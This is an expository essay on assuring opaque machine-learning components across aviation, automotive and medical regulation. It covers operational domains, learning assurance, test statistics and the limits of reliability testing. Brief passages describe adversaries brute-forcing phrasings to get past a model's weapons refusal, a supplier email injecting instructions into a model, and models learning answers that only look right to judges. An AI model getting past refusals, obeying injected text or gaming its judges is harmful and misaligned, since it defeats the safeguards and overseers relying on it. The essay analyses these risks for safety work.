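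Falling ice appears in both columns because it turns a short gap into an injury and also triggers the swerve. Engineers who analysed only the gap would overlook the swerve, which needs a different remedy.

This way of working suits an opaque component because engineers need to know when the network overlooks the ice, but not why. Triggering conditions are harder to find for a network than for the horn, where engineers can read the code and ask what happens if the altimeter is wrong. For a network, they have to think of candidate conditions and test them, and they won't think of everything.

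Putze also finds a weakness in how ISO 21448 rates hazards. ISO 26262 determines an ASIL from severity, controllability and frequency. ISO 21448 reduces the first two to yes or no and leaves out frequency, without explaining why this simpler scheme is sufficient. A dangerous situation that arises every day therefore gets the same rating as one that arises once in ten years.

### Known and unknown scenarios

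ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely, which gives four areas.

| | The car handles it safely | The car does not |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know about it | A truck with a clean, dry roof | An icy truck, after a test driver has reported one |
| Engineers do not know about it | A truck carrying a boat, which nobody thought to test | An icy truck, before anybody thought of ice |

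The aim is to make both unsafe areas small enough to meet the acceptance criterion. Analysis, simulation and test drives turn unknown unsafe scenarios into known ones. Engineers then address those by improving the system, restricting what it may do, handing control to the driver or making misuse harder. They repeat the process after each change. A note in the first edition of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), assigns verification mainly to the known unsafe scenarios and validation mainly to the unknown ones.

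Engineers can track how often testing reveals new scenarios, even though they cannot count the ones still unknown. Suppose the first 100,000 kilometres of test driving reveal 40 new kinds of unsafe scenario, the second 100,000 reveal 12, and the third reveal three. This is decent evidence that the unknown area is shrinking, provided that the test routes resemble the domain. It is weaker evidence of how much risk remains, because a single undiscovered scenario could be the deadliest.

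Restricting the domain is often the easiest remedy. The 3°C limit in the motorway example is meant to exclude icy trucks, but it also means the owner can't use the car for much of the winter. Improving the network takes more work. A network that has learned to recognise ice may get worse at something else, so engineers have to test the known safe scenarios again. With ordinary code, they can often show that a change to one branch doesn't affect the others.

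### How a domain fails

The 3°C limit does not rule out ice. A truck can come down from a mountain pass with ice on its roof and join a motorway where the air is at 6°C. The thermometer measures only the temperature around the car, and the listed conditions do not cover where other vehicles have been.

Such omissions can be hard to spot in the test results. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a skin-cancer classifier that is more likely to miss cancers in people who are not white, because its training data did not properly represent some groups. If the intended use is "adults with a suspicious mole", these patients are inside the domain, and using the classifier on them follows the instructions. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of cancers in light-skinned patients and 60% in dark-skinned patients, who make up 5% of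 the cancer patients in the test. It still catches about 93% of cancers overall.

Other failures need several conditions at once. ISO describes a motorway assistant that steers while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. An accident happens only if the car steers wrongly, the driver is inattentive, and the camera fails to notice. Low sun could dazzle the camera that watches the road and also spoil the picture of the driver's face, so engineers who test each condition separately and find them all rare could underestimate how often they occur together.

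The conditions of use combine in too many ways to test them all. Ten attributes with five values each give almost ten million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, but they will miss many of the failures that occur only when three particular values combine. *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) describes testing as still fundamental for AI-based systems but unsatisfactory, because the space is so large and coverage is hard to define.

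A system may also leave its domain without detecting it. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla intended Autopilot for roads without cross traffic, but the car allowed its use on this highway. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

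A car can use a map to identify the kind of road it is on. Fog is harder to judge, because the car may have to rely on the same camera that the fog impairs. EASA wants applicants to plan for monitoring the ODD during operation and for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data on which developers trained and tested the model. Both are needed because an image can fall within every range listed in the ODD and still be unlike anything in the data.

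### Misuse and abuse

A domain also depends on people keeping to it. ISO 21448 distinguishes direct misuse, which can cause the hazardous behaviour, from indirect misuse, which makes that behaviour harder to control or its results worse. Turning on a motorway function in a town, where the car then ignores a stop sign, is direct misuse, while falling asleep when supposed to be supervising is indirect. Manufacturers must consider both kinds of misuse if reasonably foreseeable, even if the manual forbids them.

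The standard does not cover attacks on the car's computers, which a separate standard addresses, or what it calls feature abuse. In 2019, feature abuse meant intentionally altering how the system operates. The 2022 edition still excludes it but describes it as "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". On its face, this exclusion is wider because it also covers someone who uses the system for a forbidden purpose without altering it.

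Car makers can exclude deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use from their safety cases because few drivers try to make a car's automation hurt strangers. The same exclusion would leave one of the main hazards out of a frontier model's safety case, because asking a model for help with a pathogen is such an action.

Failure rates are also a poor measure of risk when an adversary is looking for failures. A car driving in fog meets conditions it handles badly only by chance, but an adversary searches for a model's weak spots. Suppose that one phrasing in a million gets past a model's refusal to help with weapons. An ordinary user may never come across one. Someone whose program tries 10,000 phrasings an hour will find one in about 100 hours on average, and can then reuse it and publish it. The one-in-a-million rate is correct for the population of phrasings, but it is almost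 useless for estimating the risk from this person.

### A domain for a model that accepts any text

Even if every user were honest, it would be hard to write an operational design domain (ODD) for a frontier model. A developer can list languages, text lengths, file types and subjects. But two requests can match on every item and still differ in one word that makes the answer dangerous, or differ only in what the user plans to do with the answer. People also keep finding uses that the developer never considered. If the model can browse the web or run programs, its conditions of use include whatever those tools can reach. EASA's 2024 paper leaves large language models to later issues of the paper.

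Khlaaf's answer is to stop trying to assess a general model in general. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements, and no standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, with an ODD made up of five categories:

- the application, such as health or law
- the people involved, including users, the people whose data the system uses and anyone who checks its output
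- the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability
- the assets at stake, such as data, money and staff

Assessors go through combinations of these and record each hazard with its trigger, its effects and a rating for severity and frequency. In Khlaaf's template, the skin-cancer hazard gets 2B, meaning critical and probable. After the developers add a safeguard, the assessors rate the hazard again.

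This looks like a good way to find hazards. For example, the category for protected characteristics would prompt somebody to ask about skin colour. It works less well as a boundary, because the categories contain no ranges that a system could check and do nothing to keep a user within them. Khlaaf also treats the likelihood of a hazard as an open problem outside the paper's scope, so calling a hazard "probable" is a judgement rather than a measurement. The work also adds up, since Khlaaf's sample list has 17 areas of application and a company offering one model in all of them would need at least 17 assessments.

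### A case for one deployment

Separate assessments are most convincing when the company deploying the model limits what the model can do. For example, an airline might use a frontier model to sort mechanics' defect reports into 40 fault codes. Only its 600 mechanics could send reports, each limited to 2,000 characters, and the model would have no tools. A short conventional program would reject any answer that isn't one of the 40 codes.

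Now that the airline has a reference population, it can run the model on last year's 200,000 reports, estimate how often the model files a serious defect under a harmless code, and work out what would happen after such an error. Although the input is still free text, the worst the model can do is pick the wrong code. Most of the safety comes from restricting the outputs and tools, which an ordinary program can enforce, since the airline could hardly control what the text means.

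Some hazards remain inside this domain. A mechanic might paste in a supplier's email containing text that the model treats as an instruction, or the airline might buy a new type of aircraft with defects unlike last year's. The safety case also gets weaker with every tool the airline adds. If the model can order parts, a mistake can put the wrong part on an aircraft. If it can search the web, it will read text written by strangers, not just by the 600 trusted authors.

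The airline's safety case also doesn't cover anyone else's use of the same model. The developer can't make a case for the model by combining its customers' cases, because many customers don't write one and millions of people talk to the model directly. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, whoever runs the model can ignore the conditions of use.

Car suppliers have a partial solution to this problem. They often develop a part before they know which vehicle it will go into, so they state their assumptions about its use, and the car maker confirms that these hold. AI developers could do the same for customers like the airline. This would help prevent accidents but not deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to make a pathogen won't confirm the developer's assumptions.

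### Hazard analysis of the model itself

The developer therefore has to analyse the model as well as its uses. OpenAI tried this early on for Codex, a model that wrote code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, includes a hazard analysis based on the model's properties, with a caution that the analysis is not a full account of any product's safety.

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues published the method a year later in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). They explained that the hazards and failure modes of such models were often too poorly understood for a conventional analysis, so they began by measuring what Codex could do. It could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more, and it failed at programs in which several processes had to coordinate. The team used these results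 to inform its list of hazards, and assessed the risks by probability and severity. The analysis assumed that people would reach the model through a programming interface or a coding assistant.

Starting from capabilities makes sense when nobody can list the conditions of use, because a model can't give help that is beyond its abilities, whoever asks. But such an analysis soon goes out of date. Later models overcame the limits of earlier ones within a few years, and a safety claim that relies on a limit no longer holds once a model overcomes it.

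Developers have since published safety frameworks, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that these mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius tried a method used in other high-hazard industries, which examines how each command in a system could become unsafe, and found that it could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. The trial covered a single deployment inside an AI company, where the users, tools and safeguards were known, as they would not be for a model on general release.

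## Gathering evidence from data and training

After listing the hazards an opaque component could cause, engineers need evidence that it will rarely cause them. For the landing-gear horn, they got much of that evidence by reading the code. Nobody can read a neural network this way, so engineers in all three sectors examine its development, starting with the pictures or records it learned from. EASA told Asian and Pacific authorities in September that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

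Similarly, food inspectors can't test every meal, so they check the fridge temperature and where the cook keeps the raw chicken.

### Learning assurance

Aviation's approach to gathering this evidence is called learning assurance. EASA proposed it and developed the steps with Daedalean, a company working on visual landing systems. According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on "unseen operational data".

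Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and tests up the other. The second report on the Daedalean project, EASA (2021), uses a W, with two more strokes in the middle for data and training. The steps for the network that monitors the landing gear might look like this.

| Step | What the engineers do | An error this can catch |
|---|---|---|
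| Requirements | State how often the network may miss a raised wheel, and in which conditions | A target that covers only daylight |
| Data management | Collect and label pictures, then divide them into sets for training, tuning and testing | Pictures from a single airport |
| Training | Choose the type of network and its settings, and record every choice | A network that memorises its training pictures |
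| Model verification | Measure the finished model on the test pictures | Good results overall but poor ones at dusk |
| Implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer and repeat the tests there | Answers that change when the computer rounds the weights |
| Independent verification | Have people outside the team check the data and the training | A gap that the team overlooked or excused |

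Engineers have to train a network that is complex enough for its task without letting it learn quirks of the training set. A network that gets 90% right on both the training and the tuning pictures is probably too simple, while one that gets 99.9% right on the training pictures and 93% on the tuning pictures has learned those quirks. EASA lists this trade-off among the main challenges for its 2024 guidance, along with ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour".

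The implemented network needs its own tests because an aircraft's computer may store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which leaves only 256 possible values. Engineers can run the same 10,000 pictures through the original and implemented versions and examine every picture on which the two disagree.

### The machine learning constituent

The draft ED-324 has to fit all this into existing standards, which divide an aircraft into systems and then into items of software and hardware. Between systems and items it adds the machine learning constituent, a defined group of items, at least one of which contains a learned model. For the gear network, the constituent would include the program that crops each picture, the network, and the rule that turns a score of 0.93 into "gear down".

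Grouping the network with its neighbouring components makes sense because it depends on them. If the cropping program is off by 30 pixels, the network will receive pictures unlike any in its training set and perform worse, even though its weights are unchanged.

The aircraft's engineers set requirements for the constituent as they would for any other part. Within the constituent, the new standard covers the data and the model, and DO-178C still covers the ordinary code. An exact description of the trained model, including its weights and the order of its calculations, links the two standards. Programmers can treat this description as the low-level requirement that nobody could write by hand, and reviewers can check the code against it. The usual argument for software therefore applies from the description onward, but it can't establish that the weights are good.

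EASA's June draft has a similar unit called an "AI constituent". *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, compares the constituent to a tidy cartridge with messy AI sealed inside.

### A traffic-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Car makers follow much the same sequence under the AI safety lifecycle of ISO/PAS 8800. The lifecycle runs from requirements through design and data to verification, and continues after the car is on sale. Hawkins (2025) takes a stop-sign detector through one pass of the development stages in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by BSI, the British standards body.

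The engineers begin with the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They derive three requirements from that limit, the camera's frame rate, and the car's braking distance. The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. It must report no sign in at least 99% of frames where there is none, and it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

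The first requirement is not enough if engineers average it over all signs. At 50 km/h, a camera taking 30 frames a second gets about 170 frames of a sign over the last 80 metres. A network can score 95% by missing one frame in 20 of every sign, which does no harm. It can also score 95% by missing every frame of one sign in 20, perhaps because of graffiti, and the car then drives through the junction. The engineers therefore also need a limit on signs missed entirely.

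Hawkins next combines the three requirements into one, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. This score rises when the network finds more signs, raises fewer false alarms or draws boxes more accurately. The network must reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. Hawkins warns that engineers must show that this score satisfies all three original requirements. That could be difficult, because the score can stay the same if the network misses more signs but raises fewer false alarms.

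The data requirements follow from these. The pictures must resemble those from the car's camera and show only signs used on British roads, with a box around the whole of each sign. The data must include equal numbers of each sign and examples of every viable combination of conditions.

The example uses about 52,000 pictures from Germany, showing 43 kinds of sign. The engineers remove signs that British roads don't have, merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class, and use fewer of the many speed limit pictures. But these changes don't add any British signs missing from the German data. German signs also usually stand on the right of the road. This may matter little to a detector that searches the whole picture, but a reviewer should ask whether it affects detection on British roads.

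The requirement to cover combinations of conditions is the hardest to meet. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and darkness, obstruction and damage have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. One picture of each kind of sign in each combination would take about 74,000 pictures, more than the whole collection, although some combinations may not be viable. Pictures of heavy rain are especially scarce. The engineers create extra pictures with simple formulas for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and people check a random sample. The generative AI is also opaque, so the evidence about one opaque component depends partly on a second one.

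The engineers also save time by starting from the weights of a self-driving truck's network. Hawkins argues that the two driving tasks are similar enough to allow this. But the truck's data has helped shape the new network, and the five data requirements don't cover that data.

People who took no part in development prepare the verification pictures, adding hard cases such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. The aim is to show that the network sees stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, but this is weaker than it sounds. If 0.5 means that fog supplies half the colour of each pixel, it corresponds to a sign 80 metres away when visibility is about 350 metres. In thick fog, with visibility of 100 metres, the level for the same sign would be about 0.9. Hawkins allows for such a shortfall by letting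 the engineers go back and restrict the car to lighter fog.

### What the FDA asks about data

Medical software has often learned to recognise the wrong thing, like the network that classified animals by the snow behind them. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance mentions skin photographs in which the melanomas appear next to a ruler. A network can learn to detect the ruler instead of the melanoma. Test photographs from the same clinic probably contain rulers too, so the network still passes the test.

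The best protection is to test on data from a different source. The FDA recommends that manufacturers name the clinics that supplied their data, keep the test data away from the developers, and generally take it from different clinics than the development data. It suggests that test data from at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. It is more cautious about foreign data than Hawkins's example is, because patients and medical practice differ between countries. AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices.

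The safety case also needs evidence that the labels are accurate. If clinicians decided which scans show disease, the manufacturer should report how many took part, what qualifications they had and how often they disagreed. If two radiologists disagree on one scan in ten, a network that matches the first radiologist on 95% of scans may have learned that radiologist's habits rather than how to recognize the disease.

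The manufacturer should then report results for subgroups, such as patients of different ages, sexes and races. The size of the test becomes very important for these results.

### What a held-out test can guarantee

Held-out data are examples that played no part in training or tuning. Suppose the gear network gets 2% of 10,000 held-out pictures wrong. Its true error rate, over all the pictures it will meet in service, could be somewhat higher or lower, because the 10,000 were a matter of chance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the measured rate and the true rate is at most

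√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of pictures and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The engineers can be 95% confident that the true error rate lies between 0.6% and 3.4%.

The formula does not depend on any property of the network, so it works equally well for a network with two million weights, one with two trillion, or a program that chooses its output at random. This makes it very useful for opaque components, but it holds only under certain conditions.

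The pictures must be independent of one another. If the 10,000 pictures are frames from 50 landings, and frames from the same landing nearly always give the same result, the engineers effectively have about 50 examples, and the margin grows to 19 points.

The test pictures must also come from the same mix of situations as in service. The three airlines' network does much worse at night, and would miss about one raised wheel in 100 on a test set with equal numbers of day and night pictures. For the airline that makes a tenth of its landings at night, the correct figure is one in 480. Hawkins therefore wants balanced data for training but not for verification.

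Finally, the engineers must not use the test set to choose the network. If they train 100 networks and pick the one that does best on the test set, the margin has to cover all 100 and rises from 1.4 to 2.0 points. Hawkins's engineers choose a network with one set of pictures and verify it with another.

Subgroups have much wider margins of error because they contain fewer patients. With 200 patients in a subgroup, the margin is almost 10 points, so a measured accuracy of 90% could mean a true accuracy of little more than 80%. Even a margin of 1.4 points is far too wide to show that a failure happens no more than once in 100,000 hours, which requires a different kind of test.

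### Why the size of the network gives no useful guarantee

An older approach gets a guarantee from the training results alone, without held-out data. It has to allow for the possibility that training picked a network that fits the training pictures by luck, so it counts every network that training could have produced. If there are N of them, the margin becomes

√( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

The gear network has two million weights of 32 bits each, or 64 million bits. N is therefore 2 to the power of 64 million, and ln N is about 44 million. With 50,000 training pictures, the margin is 21, or 2,100 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, this guarantees nothing. A margin of 1.4 points would require about 120 billion pictures.

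The other classical measures of a network's capacity have the same problem, because they also have to cover the worst network of that size. In 2016, researchers trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned the labels almost perfectly. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so any guarantee based on size alone must be weak enough to cover it. Newer methods, which use how far a particular network can be compressed, give margins below 100 points, even for some language models. These margins are still much looser than those from a held-out test.

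EASA has supported research on these problems through a European project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). According to EASA, the project addressed practical methods and tools in three areas. The first is generalisation, the gap between results in testing and in service. The second is data, which must be complete, with some pictures of every relevant situation, and representative, with the situations in the right proportions. The third is robustness, which means that a network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Engineers can check this by brightening 10,000 pictures by 5% and counting how many answers change.

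In 2024, EASA planned to use the project's results to complete its suggestions for how applicants could show compliance. Werner and colleagues still describe the means of meeting the objectives as an open question, so an applicant has to persuade EASA that its chosen method is suitable.

### Does a good process make a good model?

A team can follow every step and still produce a dangerous network. The steps don't show what the network learned, and no one knows how much each one lowers the failure rate. DO-178C has a similar weakness, but its reviewers can at least read the design.

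The usual reply is that the process removes known causes of failure. Using data from separate clinics removes the ruler as a cue, a second labeller catches wrong labels, and tests on the aircraft's own computer catch rounding errors. This is a good reason to require these steps, but they don't address causes nobody has thought of, and a network may have many of those.

Process evidence is more convincing when it supports a test result, and even extensive training records should count for very little without a sound test. The guarantee from a held-out test depends on facts that nobody can establish from the score, such as who had access to the test pictures and where they came from. An access log can provide evidence that the developers never opened the test set, and a record of airports and times of day can provide evidence of where and when the pictures were taken.

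### Data that nobody has read

For the gear network, engineers could start from the conditions of use and work out which pictures they needed. Frontier developers instead mostly collect as much text as they can, filter it, and find out afterwards what the model can do. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) says that these datasets are so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them.

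Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 80,000 years to read it all. Developers can search and sort the text with programs, but they have no list like Hawkins's 1,728 combinations to check it against. A reviewer can ask whether a dataset includes enough heavy rain, but no one can verify that a language model's training text includes enough of everything people might ask about.

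Keeping test data separate from training data is also harder. Many published test questions are on the web, sometimes with their answers, so a model may have seen them in training. Developers search for exact copies, but this can miss translations and paraphrases.

Held-out tests can still work well for a single deployment. The airline that sorts mechanics' reports with a frontier model has 200,000 private reports that the developer never had. The formula gives it a margin of 0.3 points, regardless of the model's size or training data. The guarantee covers sorting those kinds of reports for that airline, and it stops applying if next year's reports are different.

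The model will also have abilities that nobody asked for. The web contains translated pages, computer code and chemistry papers, and a model that learns to predict the next word in them picks up some translation, programming and chemistry. In learning assurance, developers start with a requirement, gather data for it and then test against it, so an ability without a requirement has no planned test. Developers can search for dangerous abilities, and they can remove some material from the training data, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. Removing that material eliminates a known cause of a dangerous ability, though the model may still piece together part of the knowledge from ordinary biology.

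### Several stages of training

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement, where the model attempts tasks and a program or person scores the results. Every stage changes the same weights, so testing the model after the first stage gives poor evidence about the finished model. This is similar to the truck's network in Hawkins's example, except that the developer reuses the weights several times.

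Reinforcement learning changes what a reviewer has to inspect, because much of the data is generated during training. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a network that learned to direct aircraft in a simulator, with rewards for keeping them safely apart, among other goals. Its developers then froze the network for use in a trial. The evidence for this network includes how realistic the simulator is, which situations came up during training and exactly what earned a reward.

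Designers can easily make mistakes in the reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts the AMLAS method for building safety arguments to reinforcement learning, uses the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without a collision. Suppose its designers award 10 points for reaching the target, deduct 100 for a collision, and give nothing for standing still. Training will then favour driving over standing still whenever the risk of collision is below one in 11. At a 5% risk, for example, driving earns 4.5 points on average. The designers have in effect decided how much risk is acceptable, possibly without noticing and without consulting whoever set the acceptance criterion.

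A frontier model's rewards are harder to inspect than the gear data. They may come from thousands of tasks, or from people and other models judging which answer is better. If judges reward an answer that only looks right, the model learns to produce more like it. A flaw in how judges score answers can affect everything the model learns at that stage, whereas a wrong label in the gear data affects one picture.

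Regulators have only begun to deal with this. EASA added reinforcement learning to its guidance in the June draft, and comments closed on 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft also allows off-the-shelf language models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be and careful evaluation of their performance. The agency still does not consider general AI certifiable.

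### When another company trained the model

Airlines and device makers will often buy a frontier model rather than train one, so they may have no training records to show. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes a possible solution from the FDA's August discussion paper, in which the model's developer could voluntarily send the agency a confidential file on the source of its training data, the model's known failures and its results for different groups of patients. The FDA could then consult the file when reviewing any device built on that model. The file would still omit anything the developer doesn't know about its own data.

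The FDA also asks whether it should examine such devices somewhat the way medical schools examine doctors. Manufacturers would test the finished device on a set of skills and then confirm the results in real or realistic clinical conditions. Much of the evidence would come from the device's performance rather than the model's training.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the pass mark for any such test should follow from the device's design requirements, and the FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for generative AI. The comparison with doctors has another weakness. An examiner who tests a student on 50 topics can assume a lot about the untested ones, because people who can make a difficult diagnosis can nearly always tell milligrams from grams. Nobody has shown that this is true of a frontier model, so its exam has to include the easy questions too.

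## Testing for rare failures: how much is enough

A test on 10,000 held-out images can measure an error rate of around 2%. Limits on fatal failures are often thousands or millions of times lower, so engineers instead measure how long a system runs without one. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer sets a validation target, which is the amount and result of testing needed to show that the system meets its acceptance criterion.

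### The rule of three

Suppose the gear network misses one raised wheel in 1,000. Its chance of getting 3,000 raised wheels right in a row is then about 5%, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. If it does get 3,000 right in a row, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below one in 1,000.

For any failure probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

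n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Put the other way round, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. The table repeats the calculation for other limits. Its figures are for Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, and for a fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

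| Limit | Operation without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 2 months |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
| One major failure per 100,000 flight hours | 300,000 hours | 10 weeks |
| One hazardous failure per 10 million flight hours | 30 million hours | 20 years |
| One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 2,000 years |

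A single aircraft flying continuously would need about 340,000 years for the last row. Before approval, a manufacturer has a handful of aircraft, not 500.

A good car can easily fail such a test. The test is designed so that a car as deadly as the average human-driven one has only a 5% chance of passing, which means covering 275 million miles without a death. A car half as deadly has only a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of the risk still fails about one time in four. If one person dies, the distance needed to pass rises to about 435 million miles, and if two die, to about 578 million.

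Kalra and Paddock also asked how far imperfect cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers by a given margin. To have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% lower, the cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet about 500 years. Detecting a rate 5% lower would take 215 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the 11-billion-mile estimate, since about 99 people would die over that distance. It matters more for very safe cars, such as one 80% safer than human drivers, for which Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles. Even if nobody died over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.7 per 100 million miles, worse than the human rate.

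### The impossibility arguments of 1993

Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met a limit of one failure in a billion hours would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give this figure in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* and argue that nobody can show that complex software meets the limit. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Both papers are about ordinary code but mostly treat it as a black box, so their arguments apply directly to a neural network.

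Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one in ten billion per hour. At that rate, one copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Another approach is to extrapolate from debugging. Programmers fix each fault that testing reveals and record how fast the failure rate falls. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes. But the 23rd fault would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

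Redundancy may make failures rarer, but separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Suppose three teams each write a version, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would imply.

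Engineers can't easily check whether their own versions are independent either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing will probably reveal no joint failures. Engineers who then assume independence will calculate a joint failure rate about 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who knows nothing about a system except its test record. After t hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of a further s hours without one at

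t / (t + s)

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. Even odds of surviving the next billion hours would require observing that many hours of failure-free operation first.

Evidence of a good development process strengthens the result of a long test, but not by the several orders of magnitude still needed. Suppose a company has used the same method ten times and produced an excellent system every time. An observer who began with no opinion should expect the eleventh to be excellent with probability 11/12, and a 1/12 chance of a bad flight-control system is far too high.

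Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can feasibly collect. They deny that the earlier paper set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, as some readers had thought.

Regulators handle the problem differently. Aviation authorities rely on the design assurance level instead of a failure rate for software. Britain's nuclear regulator expects statistical testing, according to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. But each system in a nuclear plant usually has a more modest reliability target, because the plant has several layers of protection. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, falls between the two. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*,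 it highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, while acknowledging that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Researchers have since found four main ways to reduce the amount of testing, and each adds an assumption.

### Using what engineers already know

Bayesian inference lets engineers combine the confidence they had in a car before road testing with the test record, but it normally requires a complete prior probability distribution for the failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify such a distribution, and one chosen for convenience can determine the result.

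Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs that they can defend, and then uses the least favourable distribution consistent with them. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, the assessor is 90% confident before any road testing that the car is a hundred times safer than the limit of about one death per 100 million miles. The required test distance then falls from 275 million miles to 69 million.

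The least favourable distribution puts the remaining 10% on a car just over the limit, because that is the unacceptable car most likely to pass. That car has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while the very safe car has a 99% chance. Multiplying each chance by the assessor's earlier belief gives 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 for the safe car and 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.047 for the unacceptable one. The safe car's share of the total is 95%, so the assessor can now be 95% confident that the car is within the limit.

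The same arithmetic shows how much depends on the starting belief.

| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer than the limit | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it meets the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

One of the researchers behind the calculation defended it in December 2025, in a mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that give some confidence beforehand. That is true, but 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is much more than "some confidence". With ordinary software, developers could get part of that confidence from reading the design, but with an opaque component they have to get that part from data and training records, which are weaker evidence.

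### Growing the fleet in steps

Bishop and colleagues also suggest estimating the risk over only the next period of operation, which takes much less evidence than a claim about the long-run rate. For example, an operator who wants to run a fleet for another three months needs to know how likely an accident is in those three months. Their "confidence horizon" is the distance a fleet can cover before the risk exceeds an agreed level.

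Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how far ahead an operator can predict safety from a fleet's record. After 100 million miles without a death, an observer with no other evidence should expect a 90% chance of another 11 million without one. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would cover that distance in 11 weeks, and a fleet twice the size would cover it in five and a half. Each safe stretch increases the distance the operator can predict with the same confidence, and prior evidence can increase it further, so the operator can work out how fast to expand the fleet.

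The small risks add up, though. By the same formula, the chance of getting from 100 million miles to a billion without a death is only one in ten. Somebody also has to decide that the public may bear the risk of the first miles, when there is the least evidence.

This approach assumes that future operating conditions will be like past ones. That is reasonable for a driverless truck in an open-cast mine. But a robotaxi company usually expands by entering new cities, and the miles it has driven in Phoenix are weaker evidence about safety in Boston.

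### Dividing the target

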